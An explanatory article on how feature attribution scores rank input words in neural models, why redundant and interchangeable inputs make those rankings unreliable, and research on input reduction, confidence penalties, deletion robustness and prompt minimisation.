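# Redundant and interchangeable inputs in neural models, and why they make importance rankings unreliable

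## How inputs are scored and ranked

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input an importance score for how much it contributed to that output. These parts, called input features, may be the words of a sentence, the pixels of an image, the columns of a table or the passages that a search system fetches for a chatbot. Sorting the scores gives a ranking, and colouring the input by them gives a heatmap. Engineers use both to debug models, and auditors use them to check what a decision was based on. Both tasks are harder with neural networks, the models behind most current language and image systems. These networks often produce the same output after someone deletes most of the input or swaps some of its words for others, but the ranking can shift or even reverse.

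Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the review "The film was dull" and gives the probability that it is negative. A reader who sees a heatmap with "dull" in dark red is likely to conclude that the output depended heavily on that word and hardly at all on "the". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heatmaps as falsifiable claims about which parts of the input were more relevant to the decision. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, point out that a heatmap can also suggest that the model adds up a weighted contribution from each word, as a linear model does. Most neural networks combine words non-linearly, so the effect of one word depends on which others are present.

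### Three questions about one word

"How much did 'dull' matter?" can mean several things: how much the output would lose if only "dull" were removed, what output "dull" would produce alone, or how much credit "dull" should get when credit for the output is divided among all the words.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) writes all three scores in one notation. Let $D$ be the full set of $n$ input features and $u(S)$ the model's output when it has only the features in a subset $S$. The loss from removing feature $i$ is $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$. Its solo effect is $u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty input. Its share is most commonly defined as the Shapley value, a weighted average of the change in output from adding $i$ to each subset of the other features.

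The loss, the solo effect and the Shapley value all measure how much the output changes when a word is added to the input. The loss is the change when "dull" is added last, and the solo effect is the change when it is added first. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. If the model is a weighted sum, with $u(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j$, the order makes no difference and all three quantities equal $w_i$, so they give the same ranking. In other models the three can differ, so a ranking is ambiguous unless we know which quantity it uses.

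### The main scoring methods

The leave-one-out score measures the loss directly. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) introduced a version for words, which compares the log-likelihood of the correct label before and after erasing part of the input. Feng and colleagues, who went on to delete the lowest-scoring words one after another, use the label that the model itself predicted. For a sentence $x$ with predicted label $y$, the score of word $x_i$ is

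$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for $y$ and $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without that word. Suppose the classifier puts "negative" at 0.95 for "The film was dull" and at 0.55 for "The film was". Then "dull" scores 0.40. A score below zero means that the model grew more confident without the word.

This takes a fresh run of the model for every word, so Feng and colleagues use a shortcut. A neural language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the output with respect to the embedding is the rate at which the output changes as those numbers change slightly. The gradient score is the dot product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up):

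$$g(x_i \mid x) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(y \mid x),$$

with $e_i$ the embedding of word $i$. The reasoning is a first-order Taylor expansion. Shrinking the embedding to zero stands in for removing the word, and if the output fell at a constant rate along the way, the total drop would be the slope times the distance.

Gradient scores can mislead because they assume that the output changes at a constant rate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient score is zero, even though $x$ accounts for the entire rise. The same thing happens with a classifier whose confidence has levelled off near its maximum.

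Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the slope along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \left[\int_0^1 \partial_i F\bigl((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\bigr)\,dt\right]\cdot(x_i - x'_i).$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $\partial_i F$ is its slope with respect to the $i$-th input number, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The bracket is the average slope along the path, and the last factor is the distance covered. In the flat example, with the baseline at 0, the method gives $x$ its full credit of 1. For text, the baseline can be a zero embedding, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's entries. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

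Scores also depend on the baseline, the reference input against which a change is measured. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores one half. From a baseline of (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct for their own baselines.

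The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, recast several existing explanation methods as approximations to it and named the result SHAP. The formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr].$$

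The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the subset $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. Much of the method's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only this division meets four conditions most people find fair. The scores must add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, a feature that never adds anything must get zero, and scores for the sum of two games must be the sums of the scores for each game. The fourth condition, symmetry, matters most for redundancy. It requires two features that add the same amount to every subset to get the same score, so perfect substitutes always tie.

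The methods differ enormously in price.

| Score | What it measures | Model calls for $n$ words | For a 20-word sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Drop in confidence when one word goes | $n$, plus one for the intact sentence | 21 |
| Gradient | Slope of the output at the actual input, scaled by the embedding | 1 forward and backward pass | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Slope collected between baseline and input | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
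| Shapley value, exact | Average added contribution over all orders | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 |

Exact Shapley values are therefore out of reach for most texts, and in practice software estimates them from a sample of orders or subsets.

Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so removing a feature needs a definition. Masking replaces the feature with a neutral value, such as the average pixel. Lundberg and Lee instead average the output over the values that the missing features might take given the ones still present, often treating the features as independent to keep the calculation manageable. Sarpong and Commey note that the averages with and without this assumption agree in general only when the features really are independent, and redundant features are far from independent.

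Ranking inputs is more complicated for models that write text, because each word they produce becomes an input to the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, considers a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The earlier French words strongly help predict "noir", while the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. Which ranks first depends on whether the analyst counts the model's own earlier words as eligible inputs. Nguyen argues that a score has no definite meaning until the analyst states the quantity being explained, the output, the process that generated it, what is held fixed, and which inputs are eligible.

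### Redundant inputs, interchangeable inputs and mutability

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates redundancy with a traveller who asks three people the way to a café. The first says to go two blocks and turn left, the second repeats this, and the third says to take the second right. The traveller turns left. The first two answers are redundant inputs because they carry the same evidence, so removing only one of them doesn't change the traveller's choice. If both are removed, only the third person's directions remain, and the traveller turns right.

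*MinShap* (2026) notes that a feature may contribute substantially to a prediction and still be redundant, because other features already contain its information. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature is redundant only if changing it never alters the output, for any input. By that definition, the word "dull" would be redundant only if it were irrelevant to every review, whereas in the looser sense it can be redundant in one review and decisive in another.

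Researchers disagree about how to divide credit for the left turn. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) says a reliable method must not arbitrarily favour one of two redundant features, which suggests equal scores for the first two people. Sengupta and colleagues would credit mainly the first person and give the second close to nothing, since the second added no new information. Yet the score they propose measures only what an input adds to all the others, and they prove that it gives exact duplicates zero each. *MCIR* (2026) has a similar problem. When its method treats two near-copies alike, both come out as redundant, and picking one to represent the pair takes an extra rule or outside knowledge.

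Inputs are interchangeable if one can replace another, possibly unrelated, input without changing the output. For example, a vending machine that checks only weight and diameter will accept a steel washer that matches a coin in both. Unlike redundant inputs, interchangeable inputs don't have to be present together.

Mutability is the broader notion, the extent to which one can delete, replace or reorder parts of an input before the output changes. A shopping list is highly mutable because the shopper will buy the same groceries even if one deletes "please get", replaces "potatoes" with "spuds", and reverses the order of the items. A telephone number has almost no mutability. For language models, deletion has become a research question of its own. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) examines which parts of a prompt, the text given to the model, are necessary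 and which are redundant.

### Faithful, stable and plausible

A score or ranking is faithful if it reflects what the model actually relies on, and plausible if it convinces a person. A heatmap with "dull" at the top will look right to any English speaker, even if the classifier's prediction depended on how short the review was. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two properties and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome there, because the judge will act on it.

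An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model. They also expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and they recommend measuring faithfulness by degrees.

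Stability is a separate property. A ranking is stable across edits if it stays the same when the input changes slightly, such as when "movie" replaces "film". It is stable across models if it stays the same for two equally accurate models, such as two training runs of one network from different random starting points. Stability across edits can be defined mathematically as Lipschitz stability, which requires the distance between two sets of scores to be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs. Feng and colleagues use the term second-order sensitivity for the tendency of the scores themselves to change when the input changes slightly.

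Stability under retraining doesn't show that a ranking is faithful, since ranking words alphabetically would be perfectly stable but useless as an explanation. Redundancy also casts doubt on the inference that an unstable ranking is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg find this inference throughout the literature, where it rests on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But if two words are each sufficient for an output, a small edit may shift the model's reliance from one to the other without changing the output, and a faithful ranking would have to change too.

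A deeper problem is that a ranking assumes each input has an importance of its own. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing, what they call the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. If the review is lengthened to "The film was dull and tedious", and either adjective is enough for a "negative" verdict, the contribution of "dull" depends on whether "tedious" is already there. It contributes everything if "tedious" is absent, nothing if it is present, and half on average. Removing the words one at a time would put both near the bottom of the ranking, a failure that Covert and colleagues describe for groups of correlated features that matter a great deal together. Deleting both adjectives would overturn the verdict, but a list that scores each word separately cannot show that the verdict depends on the pair.

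## Input reduction: deleting the least important words

If a ranking correctly identifies the least important words, deleting them should change little, and the output should depend on the words that remain. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2018 with input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring word for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The remaining text was mostly nonsense, often a single word, even though leave-one-out scores tend to pick out words that look sensible to people. The models were about as confident in their answers as before.

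All three models read text with LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time. Later researchers found much the same behaviour in Transformers, the design behind current language models.

### How the procedure works

1. Run the model on the full input and note the label $y$ that it predicts.
2. Score every remaining word by its contribution to the probability of $y$.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
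4. Run the model on what is left. If it still predicts $y$, return to step 2. If not, put the last word back and stop.

Step 2 recomputes the scores each time because deleting one word can change the scores of the others. The procedure keeps the model's own prediction unchanged, whether or not it is correct, so the model is exactly as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the originals. Feng and colleagues used the gradient shortcut to compute all the scores, since it chose the same words for deletion as a full leave-one-out search.

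Always deleting the lowest-scoring word tries only one order of deletions, and a different order might lead to a shorter fragment. A second version of the procedure therefore uses beam search, which keeps several partly reduced sentences and may delete any of the $k$ lowest-scoring words at each step. The prediction still has to stay the same. Feng and colleagues set $k$ to at most five because wider beams gave similar results but took more computation. They also reduced $k$ as the sentence shrank, setting it to $\max(1, \min(5, L-3))$ with $L$ words left. A ten-word question has five candidates for deletion, a six-word question has three, and from four words down only the lowest-scoring word can be deleted.

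TextAttack, a software library for attacking language models, includes an input reduction recipe that differs from the 2018 method in two ways. It ranks words by the effect of deleting them instead of by gradients, and it never deletes stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "did". The lengths of its fragments therefore can't be compared with those from 2018.

### From a question to a single word

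One example comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the answer to each question is a stretch of text from an accompanying paragraph. According to the paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Tesla to develop a new lighting system, but Tesla used the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. The model answers the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments", at a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cuts the question down to "did", the model gives the same answer and its confidence rises to 0.91.

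However, the method deletes words only from the question. The model still sees the full paragraph, which mentions only one thing that Tesla actually spent the money on, so the paragraph may largely determine the answer whatever the question is.

That excuse doesn't apply to another example, where the paragraph contains two possible answers. Before the Super Bowl, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The reduction below shows two confidences because the model predicts the start and the end of the answer separately.

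| Question | Confidence (start, end) | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
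| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable, because a reader can no longer tell which team it is about. Yet "Broncos" had the lowest score of any word in the sentence, and removing it changed the two confidences by only 0.02 and 0.01. The model still answers "Stanford University" after every deletion. Its confidence drops only when "Where" is deleted. That drop, at least, is reasonable, because "Where" marks the question as one about a place.

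### Three tasks and a second architecture

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the validation sets of three tasks. For SQuAD, they used the DrQA reader and required it to return exactly the same stretch of text as it had for the full input. For SNLI, the model (BiMPM) judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened only the hypothesis. For VQA (visual question answering), the model answers a question about an image, and they shortened only the question.

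With beam search, the average fragment was 2.27 words long on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One SNLI premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicts a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the hypothesis is reduced to "dancing", the model still predicts a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706, even though the premise confirms that word.

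All three tasks pair the shortened text with a second input that stays intact. Feng and colleagues chose them for that reason, because a one-word question is obviously too short for a person to answer. They report similar results on sentiment analysis and on Quizbowl, a trivia game, where the text is the only input, so the intact input cannot fully explain the results.

The fragments can also produce the same predictions in a different network. Feng and colleagues took fifty reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three classes, all made with BiMPM, and fed them to the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different architecture. It gave the same prediction as BiMPM for 81.3% of them, or about 122 out of 150. This suggests that the weakness comes from something the two models share. The paper favours the way both learned as the explanation, but it could also be word statistics in their training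 data, which a later section discusses.

### What people could do with the fragments

A reduced input that looks like nonsense might still contain a real clue, so Feng and colleagues asked crowd workers to do the same tasks as the model. For each task, they sampled 200 examples that the model had classified correctly. One group saw the original inputs and another saw the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw an original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random. They chose the shortened version they preferred.

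| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The other accuracies are percentages.

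Human accuracy fell sharply on SQuAD, and on entailment pairs it was below the 33% expected from guessing. Preferences were split almost evenly, so to people the words the model "needed" might as well have been picked at random. But the results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Some fragments evidently kept a usable clue, since accuracy barely fell on neutral pairs and stayed far above chance on contradictions, and VQA workers preferred the reduced questions by about three to two.

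The workers' answers showed that the models needed far less information than people do, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, human judgement cannot tell us whether the scores were faithful.

### The overconfidence explanation

Feng and colleagues attribute the fragments mainly to overconfidence, which they trace to the standard training method, maximum likelihood. This method adjusts a network to make the correct labels of its training examples as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log f(y \mid x)$. The loss never quite reaches zero. It is 0.105 when the correct label has probability 0.9 and 0.010 when it has probability 0.99, so a network that already gets an example right can still reduce its loss by becoming more certain. Chuan Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that networks become more certain late in training without becoming more accurate on new data.

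Every example in ordinary training is a proper question or sentence with a correct label. The training data never includes "did" as a whole question, so nothing in the loss trains the network to give it low confidence. The network's output for such an input is a by-product of what it learned from real ones.

In earlier work on images, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described "rubbish examples", such as pure noise, which a person would assign to no class but a network may classify with high confidence. Feng and colleagues argue that reduced inputs are rubbish examples too, but closer to valid inputs than noise is to a photograph. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is one word away from a valid question, and one can often identify the deletion that made the input nonsensical.

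If confidence stays high after the deciding word is deleted, that word's leave-one-out score is close to zero and it falls to the bottom of the importance ranking. Deleting one word from a normal sentence often leaves enough of it intact for confidence to change in a reasonable way, which helps explain why leave-one-out heatmaps look sensible. Input reduction deletes many words in sequence, and each deletion moves the input further from anything in the network's training data. The scores can also shift sharply along the way, a problem covered in a later section.

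Two simpler fixes would be to stop training sooner or correct the confidences afterwards. Feng and colleagues tried the first on SQuAD. They saved a copy of the DrQA reader after every pass through the training data and ran input reduction on each. The earlier copies produced similar fragments, so overfitting late in training can't be the whole cause.

The usual correction afterwards is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all of them by one constant $T$:

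$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

An engineer picks $T$ on held-out data so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Feng and colleagues object that this corrects confidence on average but not on particular inputs. The formula supports their objection, because dividing every score by the same positive number never changes which label comes first. A question that can be cut to "did" without changing the answer can therefore still be cut that way at any temperature. With only two labels, even the leave-one-out ranking is the same for every $T$, because the word whose removal lowers the raw score gap most also lowers the probability most.

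Later experiments gave similar results. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, computed leave-one-out scores from temperature-scaled confidences and found that the heatmaps were no better. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tried temperature scaling on RoBERTa, a Transformer, along with label smoothing and focal loss, two training methods that discourage extreme confidence. All three improved calibration on ordinary text from MNLI, which resembles SNLI but covers more genres. None made much difference on damaged text. When the word order was scrambled, for instance, the original model kept its prediction 82.35% of the time, and the three corrected models did so between 80.39% and 81.85% of the time.

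### Is the model at fault, or the method?

When leave-one-out fails to highlight "Broncos", Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model rather than the interpretation method. The model gave the same answer without the team's name, so a heatmap that leaves "Broncos" pale is accurate, and the low score is, in the terms used earlier, implausible but faithful. An engineer who noticed it would have found a real defect in the model.

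This defence works for the first deletion and gets weaker after that. Feng and colleagues concede that leave-one-out cannot reveal a problem that appears only after several words have been removed, because it always starts from the intact sentence. The ranking for the full Tesla question estimates the effect of removing one word. It doesn't show that "did" alone would be enough, which is closer to the effect of a word on its own than to the effect of removing it. A reader who confuses the two will be misled even if every score is correct.

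A better model would not remove this difficulty. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier should stay confident when one adjective is deleted from the "dull and tedious" review. The low leave-one-out scores would then come from redundancy in the text, not from overconfidence in the model.

Wallace and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to replace the faulty confidences with a more reliable measure. Their method stores the network's internal representations of all the training examples and classifies a new input by its 75 nearest neighbours at each layer. It replaces confidence with conformity, the percentage of those neighbours that belong to the predicted class. A word's importance is the drop in conformity when that word is removed.

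The change barely reduced accuracy. On SNLI, an LSTM model scored 81.0% with neighbours and 81.2% without. The heatmaps were also cleaner, because conformity highlighted fewer words. In movie-review test sentences, which averaged 20.23 words, it highlighted an average of 3.65, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for gradients. To test whether the scores reflected context, the researchers put "terribly" in front of positive words such as "wonderful" in 66 reviews. On a ranking where 1 is the most negative word, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 with ordinary leave-one-out, 1.1 with gradients and 7.9 with conformity.

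But on some reviews the new score highlighted no words. Wallace and colleagues describe a positive review that expresses its sentiment in four distinct ways. Removing one of them has little effect on conformity because the other three still support the prediction, so no word appears to matter. Conformity is a more trustworthy measure of uncertainty, but because it doesn't respond to every small change in the input, it made the scores more vulnerable to redundancy.

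### Training a model to be unsure

If the trouble is that training never penalises confidence on meaningless input, the obvious remedy is to add such a penalty. Feng and colleagues generated reduced versions of all the training examples and fine-tuned each model, that is, trained it further, to be accurate on the normal examples and uncertain on the reduced ones. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} \mathbb{H}\bigl(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\bigr).$$

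The first sum runs over the normal examples and is ordinary maximum likelihood. The second runs over the reduced inputs $\tilde{x}$, and $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Entropy is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly. With three labels, it is about 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and at most about 1.10, when each label gets one third. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second sum and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of normal examples and two of reduced ones.

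*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) had already used a term that rewards entropy on normal training examples, to help networks generalise. Feng and colleagues used the same kind of term on inputs where a model should be unsure.

| Task | Mean reduced length, before | Mean reduced length, after | Model accuracy, before | Model accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
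| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the reduced inputs got longer. The Tesla question now shrinks to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52 instead of 0.91. "Two man is dancing on the street" shrinks to "two man dancing", which keeps the words that conflict with the dancers being a man and a woman.

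Feng and colleagues then repeated the human studies. On SQuAD, F1 on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, recovering about 40% of the loss from the first reduction. On VQA, accuracy rose from 40.60 to 51.85, recovering roughly a third. SNLI improved much less. Accuracy on entailment rose from 27.66 to 32.37, still no better than guessing, while contradiction rose from 60.60 to 63.90 and neutral fell from 52.66 to 50.50. Longer fragments are easier to understand, so the comparison with random deletions of equal length is a fairer test. In that comparison, the preference for reduced inputs rose from 53.70% to 62.75% on SQuAD and by seven to eight points in each SNLI class, but stayed at about 62% on VQA.

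Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on inputs shortened to the same lengths by deleting words at random. This neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer, so not just any meaningless input helps. The fragments that help are the ones that already fool the model, and finding them requires an importance score. The result is therefore encouraging for gradient scores as a search tool, whatever their value as explanations.

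A weakness of the evaluation is that the same procedure produced the training fragments and then measured the improvement. A model might learn to be unsure about the kind of fragment this procedure finds and remain overconfident about others.

### Later attempts at the remedy

Transformers have the same problem, and the same remedy partly works on them. Gupta and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the words at once and found that RoBERTa kept its prediction for 69% to 83% of inputs, depending on the dataset. Crowd workers judged about 86% of a sample of these halved sentences meaningless. Gupta and colleagues then added an entropy term for text damaged in nine ways, including deletion, replacement and shuffling. This lowered the share of unchanged predictions to an average of 35% across the nine, although accuracy on normal text sometimes dropped by more than one percentage point.

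They got a better balance with a more direct method, which adds an "invalid" label and trains the model to assign it to damaged inputs. On MNLI, this model detected 97.10% of the damaged inputs and scored 85.44% on normal ones. The entropy-trained model detected 89.22% and scored 86.11% when it rejected inputs below a confidence threshold. The original model with a threshold detected only 57.95%.

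*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) applied the entropy term only to shuffled sentences. The researchers made 100 random reorderings of each test pair and counted the pair if the model labeled at least one of them correctly. With the entropy term, RoBERTa's count on MNLI fell from 98.4% of pairs to 32.8%, while its accuracy on normal pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%. On two of three harder test sets, accuracy fell by one to three points. The researchers saw room for improvement because the count had not approached zero, but a third may be as low as it can reasonably go, since a model that gave every scrambled pair the same label would be correct about a third of the time.

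Another variant targets reliance on keywords. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, hid much of the context, left the keywords visible, and trained the model to spread its probability evenly over the labels. They wanted classifiers to notice when a text is about something outside their training, such as a sentence about eating an apple given to a classifier for news about the company Apple. On Amazon reviews, they measured how well the model's confidence separated familiar product categories from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Training for even probabilities alone raised the score of BERT, another Transformer, from 80.56 to 82.60. Adding a task in which the model guessed hidden keywords from their context raised it to 85.48. Classification accuracy did not fall. This method also depends on a ranking of words, because it picks keywords by how much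 attention the model pays to them.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data did not remove the need for special training. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added more than 43,000 such questions, and models trained on it can reply that there is no answer. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tested a BERT model trained this way in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. Because it is unclear how a model should respond to unnatural text such as word fragments, they swapped words or names in real questions to produce new ones that mostly read naturally. They counted an attack as successful if the model kept its old answer with higher confidence. Swapping a single word succeeded on more than 60% of the questions the model had tried to answer, with only 32 replacements sampled at each step, and a larger search succeeded on 95%. A manual check found that some altered questions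 were ill-formed or still had the same answer, but most of the vulnerable questions had at least one valid counterexample. Training on altered questions reduced the problem substantially without lowering accuracy on the normal test set.

The hardest test of the entropy remedy came from Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions*. Beam search can miss a bad deletion, so they looked for proof that none exists. Their requirement is that no deletion may make the model more confident than it was on the full text:

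$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') \le P(\hat{y} \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ obtained by deleting words from } x,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original prediction. The number of possible deletions doubles with each extra word, too many to check one by one. Interval bound propagation instead computes an upper and a lower limit for every number inside the network, wide enough to cover all the deletions together. If the upper limit on the final probability is no higher than the original confidence, the input passes. The limits are loose, so some harmless inputs fail.

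Welbl and colleagues applied this to the Decomposable Attention Model, the network that had accepted BiMPM's fragments, deleting words from the premise. Verified accuracy is the percentage of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also pass verification.

| Training method | SNLI accuracy | SNLI verified | MNLI accuracy | MNLI verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22 | 2.83 | 60.00 | 7.77 |
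| Entropy term | 77.32 | 5.82 | 60.74 | 8.83 |
| Worst deletions found by beam search | 76.09 | 5.48 | 58.74 | 0.45 |
| Interval bounds | 75.51 | 18.36 | 44.95 | 17.44 |

The entropy term helped on both datasets without reducing accuracy, but it left more than nine inputs in ten without a guarantee. Training on the interval bounds themselves did much better but lowered accuracy on MNLI by 15 points. The requirement is strict because any rise in confidence counts as a failure, so a model could pass on few inputs even after its largest rises have been eliminated. Deleting a hedging word like "somewhat" can also legitimately raise confidence.

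Loose bounds are not the main reason for the low figures. Welbl and colleagues could test every deletion for SNLI inputs of up to twelve words, and only 5.13% of these inputs passed after standard training and 8.90% after entropy training. Training on the worst deletions that beam search found raised the figure to 31.90%, higher even than the 20.68% from training with interval bounds.

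## Deleting, replacing and reordering words in language-model prompts

The models in the 2018 experiments only had to pick a label or a stretch of text, and a fragment such as "did" could be enough. Large language models write their answers word by word, and their prompts may contain instructions, worked examples and whole documents. These prompts, too, can often be changed heavily without affecting the output. A search that checks the output after every deletion can sometimes remove more than half of the prompt. A fixed rule, such as dropping all prepositions, is much more likely to lower accuracy. Replacing or reordering words has different effects from deleting them, and a word that is essential under one operation may be dispensable under another.

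### Deleting words while the output stays the same

Alfageeh and colleagues shortened prompts with delta debugging, a method from software engineering. Zeller and Hildebrandt published its algorithm, ddmin, in 2002 as a way to shrink an input that makes a program fail until only the part that causes the failure is left. For prompts, the property to keep is the model's original output. Unlike input reduction, ddmin needs no importance scores. It tries to delete large pieces first and then smaller ones:

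1. Split the text into two pieces.
2. Test each piece alone. If one of them gives the original output, keep only that piece and return to step 1.
3. If none does, delete each piece in turn. If the rest of the text gives the original output, keep the rest and return to step 2 with one piece fewer, but never fewer than two.
4. If that fails too, double the number of pieces and return to step 2. Stop when the pieces can't get any smaller.

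Suppose an eight-word prompt works only if words 3 and 6 are both present. Neither half works alone, so the algorithm moves on to four pairs of words. No pair works alone either, but the prompt still works after the algorithm deletes words 1 and 2, and then words 7 and 8. The algorithm goes on to single words, deletes words 4 and 5, and stops with words 3 and 6.

The result is 1-minimal, so deleting any one of the remaining words would change the output. A shorter prompt made of other words may still exist. If either the third or the sixth word were enough to preserve the output, ddmin would keep the first half, because it tests that half first, and would end with the third word alone. The result would omit the sixth word even though it works equally well.

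Alfageeh and colleagues shortened a 1,749-character prompt that used worked examples to teach a model to translate programming requests into logical expressions (few-shot prompting). They counted a deletion as harmless only if the model still produced the original expressions for two new test inputs on both of two runs. They tried six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words). On average, they could remove 65.3% of the characters, with a range from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The shortened prompt for the Llama model had about 29 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

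The search removed 72.6% of the notes on how one example relates to the next, but only 42.6% of labels such as "P1" for the first request. In one minimised prompt printed in the paper, the line that gives the model its role, the instruction to follow the format and the closing rules all disappeared. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that models rely on the logical structure of the examples and not on the prose, but the difference is only one of degree. The individual requirements, short phrases in plain English, lost 45.5% of their characters, slightly less than the 50.6% for the logical expressions. All of these figures varied widely between runs.

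The shortened prompts were also less reliable than they had appeared during the search. When the researchers ran each one ten more times at temperature zero, four of the six models matched the full prompt's output every time, but the other two sometimes left out a requirement or an expression. The study used only one prompt and two test inputs, so the 65.3% figure may not apply to prompts in general.

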